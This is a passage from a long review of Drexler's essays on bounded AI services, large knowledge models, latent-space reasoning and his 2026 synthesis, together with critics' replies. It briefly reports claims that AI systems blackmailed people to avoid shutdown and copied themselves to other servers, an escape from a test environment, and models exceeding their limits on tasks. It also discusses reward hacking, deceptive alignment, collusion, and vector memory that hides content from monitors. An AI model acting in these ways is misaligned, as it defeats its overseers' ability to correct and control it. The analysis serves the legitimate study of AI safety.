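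Replies to Drexler's essay mix the same two kinds of disagreement. On a mailing list where a subscriber had forwarded it, John Clark was surprised that Drexler still made the argument. Clark said, without citing sources, that AI systems had already used blackmail to avoid being turned off and had copied themselves to other servers. The essay can account for such behavior, since a model that has read many stories about threatened people may act like them. If that is the cause, better training might remove the behavior, but the blackmail would still be real until then. Clark also argued that once a neural network is complicated enough, it is reasonable to say that it did something because it wanted to, which is a proposal about how to use the word "want".

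In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry agrees with Drexler, having reached similar conclusions independently. He distinguishes the fixed drives of evolved creatures, which are tied to a sense of self, from the narrow, context-dependent goals of software. By his definition, a language model that misleads someone only appears to deceive, because after deployment its future spread doesn't depend on whether the trick works. But during training, answers that fool the evaluators do affect which parameters are kept. The distinction also doesn't help the person who was misled, as Boudry partly concedes. Commenters objected that agents now pursue goals over longer and longer periods, and pointed to a recent break-out from a test environment.

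### Latent space and its capacity

An AI system needs to keep knowledge from one task to the next, even if it doesn't need a lasting self. Language models store most of their knowledge in their parameters, where particular facts are hard to find or correct. Drexler wants to move that knowledge into an external store, written in the form that models already use internally.

He explains that form in *LLMs and Beyond*. A language model turns each piece of text into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers that one can picture as an arrow in a space with as many dimensions, called the latent space. Each layer of the network revises the vectors, drawing on those for earlier parts of the text, and words reappear only at the output. Researchers have found that each vector combines dozens of components from a vocabulary of millions of learned concepts. Vectors for related meanings point in similar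 directions. Drexler therefore thinks people who say that models just predict words from statistics are confusing the training objective with what the training produces.

Latent space has room for a huge number of concepts. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point the same way. It is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. In a space with *d* dimensions, the similarity of two random vectors averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√*d*. Meta's Llama models use 4,096 dimensions, so the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016. A similarity of 0.15 is 9.6 standard deviations from the average, and two random vectors have less than one chance in 10²¹ of reaching it. Even with 10²⁰ vectors already in place, a new random one would have a better than 90 percent chance of staying below 0.15 with all of them. The space can therefore hold more than 10²⁰ vectors with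 similarities below 0.15, far more than the number of synapses in a human brain.

A footnote in the essay equates a similarity of 0.05 with an angle of less than 3 degrees, but the angle is about 87 degrees, within 3 degrees of a right angle. The error doesn't undermine the argument, which depends on unrelated concepts being nearly perpendicular.

A vector may hold less knowledge than the number of available directions suggests. Picking one vector out of 10²⁰ conveys about 66 bits, roughly the information in a short sentence. A vector can carry more by combining concepts, but it also takes up space. At two bytes per number, 4,096 numbers occupy 8,192 bytes, enough for about 8,000 characters of plain English. *One Token per Multimodal Evidence* (2026) tests latent memory for images and text. Consistent with these sizes, it finds that latent memory saves storage for all but tiny images, while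 text is often easier to store as text.

### From a machine language to a knowledge store

Drexler first worked out the idea in *QNRs* (2021), a 175-page report for the Future of Humanity Institute on quasilinguistic neural representations. A QNR replaces the words of human language with vectors and the syntax with a graph of links among them. In a two-page summary, *Language for Intelligent Machines*, Drexler (2021) argues that QNRs are strictly more expressive than human language, because a vector can stand for any word and a graph can represent the structure of any sentence, and both can do more. For instance, a vector can describe a particular face better than a phrase can. Machines would translate text into QNRs, reason in them and add their results to a shared store, much as scholars add to a literature.

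In a forum post, *QNR prospects are important for AI alignment research*, Drexler noted that language models had memorized the first 824 digits of pi. He found it implausible that training a giant network was the best way to store them.

By March 2025, when Drexler published *Large Knowledge Models*, the basic unit had become a bundle of vectors, with graph databases as a complement for names and relationships. He had also broadened the purpose, and now hoped that large knowledge models (LKMs) would show governments what is technically possible and where their interests coincide, in time to affect policy.

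To see how an LKM would work, suppose a paper reports that an enzyme works best at 37°C. A model compresses the finding into a bundle of vectors, which the system stores with links to the paper and to information about the paper's reliability. Later, an engineer asks which enzymes suit a reactor that runs at 50°C. The system turns the question into a vector, finds the stored bundles whose vectors are nearest to it, and feeds them directly into a language model without converting them to text. Then a new study shows that the first laboratory's thermometer was faulty and that the best temperature is 48°C. The system corrects that bundle without changing the others. It combines the corrected figure with data on the reactor, concludes that the enzyme would probably work there, and saves the conclusion with links to both sources. If either source later proves wrong, anyone can look up which conclusions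 depended on it.

| | Model weights | Retrieved text | Large knowledge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the finding is | Spread over billions of parameters | In a passage | In a bundle of vectors |
| Source | Cannot be attached | Stays with the passage | Linked to the bundle |
| Correction | Retraining, with possible side effects | Replace the passage | Replace the bundle |
| Combination | Happens in training, with no record | Model starts again from the passages each time | System saves the result with its sources |
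| Readable by people | No | Yes | Only after translation |

Much of the advantage over storing knowledge in weights comes from keeping it outside the model, which ordinary text retrieval also does. An AI system could even save its conclusions as written notes with citations. Drexler argues for vectors in particular on the grounds that they hold meaning more densely than text and that repeatedly translating ideas into words degrades them.

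Peter McCluskey spent months on the QNR report and warned that his review, cross-posted as *QNR prospects*, pushed the limits of his understanding. He compared the advance to programmers' switch from tangled jumps to subroutines. He guessed that the difficulty of finding one belief in a model like GPT-3 grows roughly in proportion to the amount of knowledge in the model, but would hardly grow with QNRs, because each concept would have its own fairly small representation. He also thought that better stores of knowledge could make AI more valuable without making it more agent-like, though they would speed up learning in any agents that people built. He wondered what would happen if an AI whose goal was defined in such a store became able to edit the definition.

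McCluskey doubted that vectors would be easy to share, because different systems would need a standard semantic space. A reader who went back to the report after talking with him still couldn't define a QNR precisely. A later comment, evidently McCluskey's, reaffirmed the review and predicted that QNRs would help alignment somewhat more than they would speed up AI.

### What experiments have found

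Researchers have since built parts of such a system. In *CLaRa* (2025), He, Bai and colleagues at Apple and the University of Edinburgh compressed documents into vectors and had a language model answer questions from them. With documents compressed to a quarter of their original length, the model averaged 39.86 percent on four test sets, compared with 37.67 percent when it read the full text. When they trained retrieval and answering together, their best version averaged 40.30 on F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer, but the best text-based system scored 41.96.

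*Memorilla* (Fallahpour, Idehpour and colleagues, 2026) came closer to an LKM. Its system encodes each document once and stores the vectors. For each question, a trained module processes the whole store and passes only 16 vectors to an unmodified language model. Users can add documents without retraining the language model. On FactKG, a test of checking claims against a knowledge base, the system scored 84.33 percent, against 80.43 percent for the same language model given all the text. But the memory module was trained on the benchmark's training questions and the language model was not, which may explain part of the gap.

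On questions about stories, Memorilla beat text retrieval by 7.02 points for "how" and 4.91 for "why", but lost by 3.45 for "who" and 2.93 for "which". It seems to keep the gist but lose names. On PubMedQA, where the source texts are short, it scored 59 percent, while several text-based methods scored 67 or more. *Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026) similarly found that text did better when the answer appeared word for word or in one place, and that latent memory became more competitive when a model had to combine evidence.

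These results partly support Drexler's claim about density and suggest that a good store would also keep the text. They hardly test his hope that knowledge will improve as it accumulates. CLaRa and Memorilla retrieve from documents, but neither had to correct a mistaken finding, or merge two findings into a third and save it with its sources. Memorilla's encoder and language model also came from the same family, Qwen, so McCluskey's question about a shared standard remains unanswered.

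### Can people read it?

Drexler expects LKMs to make AI reasoning easier to interpret, because people could trace conclusions to their sources. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who recommends Drexler's work in *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, asks how they would affect transparency compared with reasoning in natural language. A store of vectors is easier to inspect than model weights, because people can find an entry, look up its source, or delete the entry and see what changes. But it is harder to inspect than text, because a translation into words will leave out whatever only vectors can express. Drexler granted in his forum post on QNRs that in the worst plausible case, people would recognize an entry's topic while its content stayed "substantially opaque". A link to a source doesn't fix this, because it shows where an entry came from but not whether the vectors represent the source correctly.

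A reader of that post raised another problem, which he called "conservation of computation". He argued that if a system performs better with concepts that people don't understand, forcing it to use a tidy store will push those concepts elsewhere in the system. Drexler replied that this assumes a single agent with a single learning process, whereas designers can divide the work among many systems and give each one only the resources its task needs. That would limit where hidden knowledge could go, but the large general models that read and write the store would still have plenty of room for it.

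The same issue arises for reasoning. Many models reason by writing out their steps, which people can monitor. In latent reasoning, a model feeds its last internal vector back in as the next input instead of writing out words. *Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (2026) notes that these vectors carry more information per step, but that people can't write examples of correct steps for training because the steps have no readable form. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) leaves open whether the leading models will switch to latent reasoning, and notes that reducing each step to text discards a great deal of information, which gives developers a reason to switch.

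Researchers disagree about how well they can read these vectors. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) tested models with up to 8 billion parameters and concluded that the vectors represent meaningful steps, which researchers can steer. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) compared latent reasoners with matched controls and found that patterns earlier researchers had taken for latent reasoning also appeared in models without the feedback loop, and even in untrained ones. That should make people wary of translated knowledge too, because a plausible translation of a vector may not be faithful.

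Illegible knowledge would be a particular problem for Drexler. His agency architecture needs people and monitoring systems to understand what other systems propose, and his argument against collusion relies on narrow channels between systems. A shared store that every system reads and writes in vectors would be a very wide channel. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey, mentions that latent memory avoids exposing its contents in plain text, which protects privacy but makes oversight harder. Developers could keep the source text beside each bundle and require systems to state every new conclusion in words. They would lose some of the speed and nuance that vectors offer, but the Memorilla results suggest that the text would also help with names and details.

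## The 2026 synthesis, its readers and the test of events

In January 2026 Drexler drew the series together in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a short essay that covers two years of work and 27 articles. He describes it as a map for new readers and a way for returning readers to see how the pieces depend on each other.

### One argument from 27 essays

Drexler argues, roughly, that if intelligence is a resource, people can apply it to bounded tasks and keep control of very capable systems. Those systems expand implementation capacity, making abundance possible and letting states build defenses in enormous numbers. Abundance makes a larger share less worth fighting for, and uncertainty about who would win makes an arms race a bad bet. Structured transparency then lets rivals check on one another while they change course.

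Some of these links matter more than others. If people can't steer advanced AI, they can't count on it to build their defenses or run an inspection system, so most of the hopeful part of the argument fails. The argument from uncertainty still holds, and may even get stronger, because racing toward systems nobody controls is an even worse bet. Verification may be easier to replace. In a footnote, Drexler grants that it may not be strictly necessary, since deterrence has kept nuclear rivals stable, but he prefers defenses because deterrence can fail catastrophically.

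Another footnote lists the remaining dangers, including reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing the job, and deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while pursuing a different goal. Drexler calls these engineering and governance problems, "not inevitable consequences of capability itself". He may be right, but avoidable problems can still go unsolved, and the synthesis gives little idea of how hard these are to solve.

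Drexler also claims that AI development has gone the way he expected in the series. He writes that compound AI systems, which combine several models and tools, have become dominant, and that orchestration, or coordinating the parts, has become central. In his June 2025 essay on orchestration, *Orchestrating Intelligence*, he suggested that even being a generalist would become a specialized role. In his view, the "agentic" products companies now sell mostly organize work on tasks and don't pursue goals of their own.

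He supports the claim about compound systems by quoting one sentence that Berkeley AI Research published in February 2024. The series was just beginning then, so the quotation shows that the trend existed but not what happened over the next two years. His 2019 report is better evidence of foresight. A compound system also isn't necessarily bounded. An agent that works for weeks toward an open-ended goal can consist of many models and tools, and the number of parts doesn't determine who chooses the goal.

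### Cotton-Barratt's guide

The most careful response to the synthesis came from Owen Cotton-Barratt, who has read Drexler on AI for more than a decade and has discussed his ideas with him. He wrote *How and why to read Drexler on AI* because he kept recommending the essays to people who then didn't know what to do with them.

Cotton-Barratt thinks Drexler is mostly doing three things. The first is mapping where the technology is going, including how it might get around apparent bottlenecks. The second is pushing back on anthropomorphism. Cotton-Barratt reports that Drexler can seem "almost triggered" when people talk about "the AI" as if there would be only one. The third is what Cotton-Barratt calls "strategic judo". Drexler wants to change the situation governments face, and their understanding of it, until their own interests push them toward good outcomes, rather than tell them how to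 handle the big challenges of AI.

In the guide, Cotton-Barratt warns that the essays are abstract and dense and avoid some questions. He advises against reading them line by line like a mathematical text, because an attack on familiar concepts may make no sense until the reader has seen all of it. He suggests reading an entire article first, then going back to test it on concrete examples.

He also lists six topics on which Drexler says little, though he grants in a footnote that Drexler sometimes touches on several of them. The table pairs each topic with the closest thing to an answer in Drexler's writing.

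| Open question | Partial answer |
|---|---|
| When would people want agents anyway? | For fast tasks such as driving; otherwise he sees little reason to |
| What if only a few companies can afford the largest models? | Developers can make copies diverge, which bears on collusion but not on economic power |
| Which effects will come first? | Secure software, then transparency, production and defenses |
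| How could a hypercapable world go badly wrong? | Through human misuse, or through AI that pleases people and weakens their judgment |
| Where does the path branch, and what could influence it? | At a late change of policy, once the risks have mounted |
| What technical or policy work would help most? | Contingency plans, research on verification and large knowledge models |

The gap in the first row is the most serious, because the approach loses much of its value if people build powerful general agents for reasons Drexler considers poor. The gap in the last row may frustrate sympathetic readers most, because the essays call for contingency plans but contain few detailed enough to adopt. Cotton-Barratt himself asks which concrete actions would count as steps toward a Paretotopian world, and whether anyone can outline realistic scenarios for the strategic change Drexler describes.

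He used to hope other writers would translate Drexler for different audiences. He now thinks people have to work out the ideas for themselves, much as a mathematician masters a proof by learning to rederive it. His articles on decomposing agency and on AI takeoff and nuclear war came from reading Drexler this way.

On LessWrong, where Cotton-Barratt also posted the guide, a participant in the 2019 debate over CAIS said that Drexler ignores such questions even when others raise them, and found this "totally inexplicable". Cotton-Barratt suggested, without vouching for it, that Drexler may think other people are better placed to answer and may find the questions a distraction from his main message. The complaint is slightly too broad, since Drexler has answered critics in forum threads on collusion and on knowledge stores, though usually on the points his theory covers most fully.

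### Complaints about the writing

The synthesis itself got a rough reception in the same thread. One reader asked whether it read like "AI slop", complained of vague, oversized metaphors, and said that Pangram, an AI-text detector, seemed to rate it as substantially AI-written. Someone pointed out that Drexler had disclosed his process. He says in a note at the end that he wrote the series, that Anthropic's model Claude identified and summarized its conceptual core, and that he then steered the revisions and edited the result. The first reader accepted this but still found the essay unreadable because it rarely explained how anything would work.

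Another commenter, who went through it sentence by sentence, couldn't tell what it meant to call intelligence a resource and not an entity, and wanted evidence for the promise of "rock-solid" software. Drexler argues for that promise in another essay, which is named in a footnote. Other sentences are harder to defend. The prediction that "costs will fall, or performance will rise, or both" rules out very little, and "Expanding implementation capacity creates hypercapable world" is missing an article, an error that a human editor is more likely to make than Claude.

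The same commenter also disputed the statement that optimization means minimizing the use of resources, objecting that a salesman wants to sell as many goods as possible. Drexler was writing about tasks with a fixed result, and he is right that spending less is better for those. But companies often assign open-ended tasks, such as "sell as much as you can." The objection is substantive because Drexler's argument that bounded tasks don't create a drive to acquire resources doesn't cover such tasks.

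Cotton-Barratt took the complaints as strong evidence that the synthesis is a bad place to start, and changed his guide to say so. He had valued it, but realized that he had mostly learned how ideas he already knew fitted together. He now suggests that newcomers pick a topic from one of the overviews and read the essay behind it.

Drexler warns in the synthesis that complex ideas tend to "round to false" as they spread, because people drop the qualifications. The synthesis runs that risk itself, since it summarizes 27 essays in a few pages. A machine proposed text and Drexler chose and revised it, a process that resembles his own agency architecture on a small scale. The result suggests that human review doesn't guarantee quality, even when the reviewer knows the subject as well as he does.

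### The 1995 predictions

When Cotton-Barratt posted the guide on the EA Forum, a commenter asked why anyone should trust Drexler about the future. The evidence was a set of predictions made in 1995 by Drexler and six others from the Extropians, an online group of libertarian transhumanists. They estimated when humanity would achieve things like indefinite lifespans and self-reproducing machines that consume asteroids. Maxwell Tabarrok introduced a retrospective on these forecasts in a 2023 post, *A Double Feature on The Extropians*.

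According to the commenter, Drexler came last of the seven. He had expected that by 2026 there would be complete molecular assemblers, uploaded minds and a substantial part of the economy outside the solar system, and that doctors could revive people frozen after death.

A defender answered that in *Engines of Creation* (1986) Drexler had predicted a global hypertext system within a decade, when hardly anyone else imagined one, and that he has since almost entirely stopped giving dates. Cotton-Barratt agreed that timing was never Drexler's strength, but asked how the forecasts would look if the events happened over the next 30 years, which would make Drexler's timing wrong by a factor of two. He thought this outcome quite plausible and would call it mostly a win. The critic promised to eat a hat if more than one of the events happened by then.

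The critic's better point was that Drexler had made arguments about the future that convinced many people and turned out badly wrong, yet his standing in these circles hadn't suffered. The critic added that plenty of people with more expertise in AI had not made such mistakes. Cotton-Barratt replied that he wasn't asking anyone to defer to Drexler, only to read him and judge the arguments.

That is a reasonable answer for an argument that readers can check, such as the one about bounded goals. It works less well for the claim that production could grow a thousandfold, which most readers can't check and which resembles the old forecasts. Drexler still defends the physics behind those forecasts. In the synthesis he cites a 2006 review by a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, which by his account endorsed the physical principles of atomically precise fabrication and called for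 a research program. But a physically possible technology can still take a century to build, and his strategy depends on the defenses being built in time.

His record on AI is better. Scott Alexander, who reviewed the 2019 report when it came out, has since called it one of the best-aged works of AI futurism and gave Drexler "lots of credit" for it. In another forum discussion, a supporter praised him for foreseeing millions of AI systems instead of one huge one, and for expecting deep learning to remain the main method. Someone replied that a list of successes means little without a comparison to other forecasters, especially for a prediction as safe as the one about deep learning. A fair list would also include his expectation that specialized systems would do most of the work, which the success of large general models contradicted.

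### A small circle of readers

One reader on the EA Forum called *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* their biggest update on existential risk from AI since the release of ChatGPT. The same person had just recommended Drexler to someone who was working on breaking up tasks as a method of AI control, the study of how to use AI safely without trusting it. Drexler hopes his ideas will spread in this way, with an analyst absorbing the framework, an advisor coming across the analyst's work, and a decision-maker eventually asking better questions.

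There is little public sign that Drexler's ideas have reached a wide audience. Most of the discussion was on LessWrong and the EA Forum, whose users already follow AI safety closely, and Cotton-Barratt's guide drew two comments on his own Substack. Keith Henson (2025), in *Fwd*, sent the November essay to Extropian mailing lists. The web archive showed 11 views after 11 days, though subscribers could also have read it by email. Henson asked what might go wrong with an AI in one of his stories that mainly wants humans and other AIs to think well of it. One answer is Drexler's fear of systems that people select for being pleasing.

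Alexander also told his large audience about the Substack, so the essays may have many silent readers. Drexler ends the synthesis by asking readers to share it and "Help make R > 1". In epidemiology, R > 1 means that each case leads to more than one other, so the outbreak grows.

### AI systems in late 2026

Cotton-Barratt says that Drexler's account of AI design is meant to show people what they could build, and is not quite a prediction or a recommendation. On that reading, no new product could refute it. But Drexler cites recent developments in his favor, so it is fair to consider later ones too. The comparison that follows is not Drexler's.

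Large organized systems can work. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. If every agent ran the whole time, that is 880,000 hours of work, or about a century. People could have read only a small fraction of it as it happened. But they could still set the problem, and a computer checked the finished proof, so nobody had to trust the agents to know that the answer was right.

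This is close to what Drexler has in mind, a superhuman effort on a task with a definite end. It is also an unusually favorable case, because a factory plan has no proof checker, and people who want to know whether the plan is safe have to rely on critics and monitors that could be wrong. The result also doesn't show that the work needed separate systems with opposed roles, which his argument against collusion requires.

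Other evidence fits his view less well. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* and Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported that models working on assigned tasks had exceeded their limits. Assigning a bounded task therefore doesn't by itself keep a model's behavior within bounds. As Soares would expect, a system whose only goal is to finish its task may still get around obstacles in its way.

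These incidents weaken Drexler's suggestion that AI can be more bounded and steerable than people in every role, at least as a description of current models. They don't show that the models had lasting goals of their own, and his theory allows for misbehavior that comes from training or badly specified tasks. They also don't refute the agency architecture, which relies on other systems to catch a bad step, though they would count against it where independent monitors were in place and missed the problem.

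People are also building agents that don't fit such a structure. In *Import AI 443*, Jack Clark (2026) discussed Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and reply to each other. Earlier experiments had involved tens or perhaps hundreds of agents, and he called Moltbook the first to combine a much larger scale with the messiness of the real world. He wondered what would happen if the agents had a currency to trade in, or began offering people money to do tasks for them.

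The second possibility would reverse Drexler's arrangement, with machines assigning the tasks. Moltbook doesn't show that agents want to do this, since people set them up and let them run. It does help answer the first question on Cotton-Barratt's list. Some people will run agents without a defined job because they find it interesting, and the argument that services are just as useful gives them no reason to stop.
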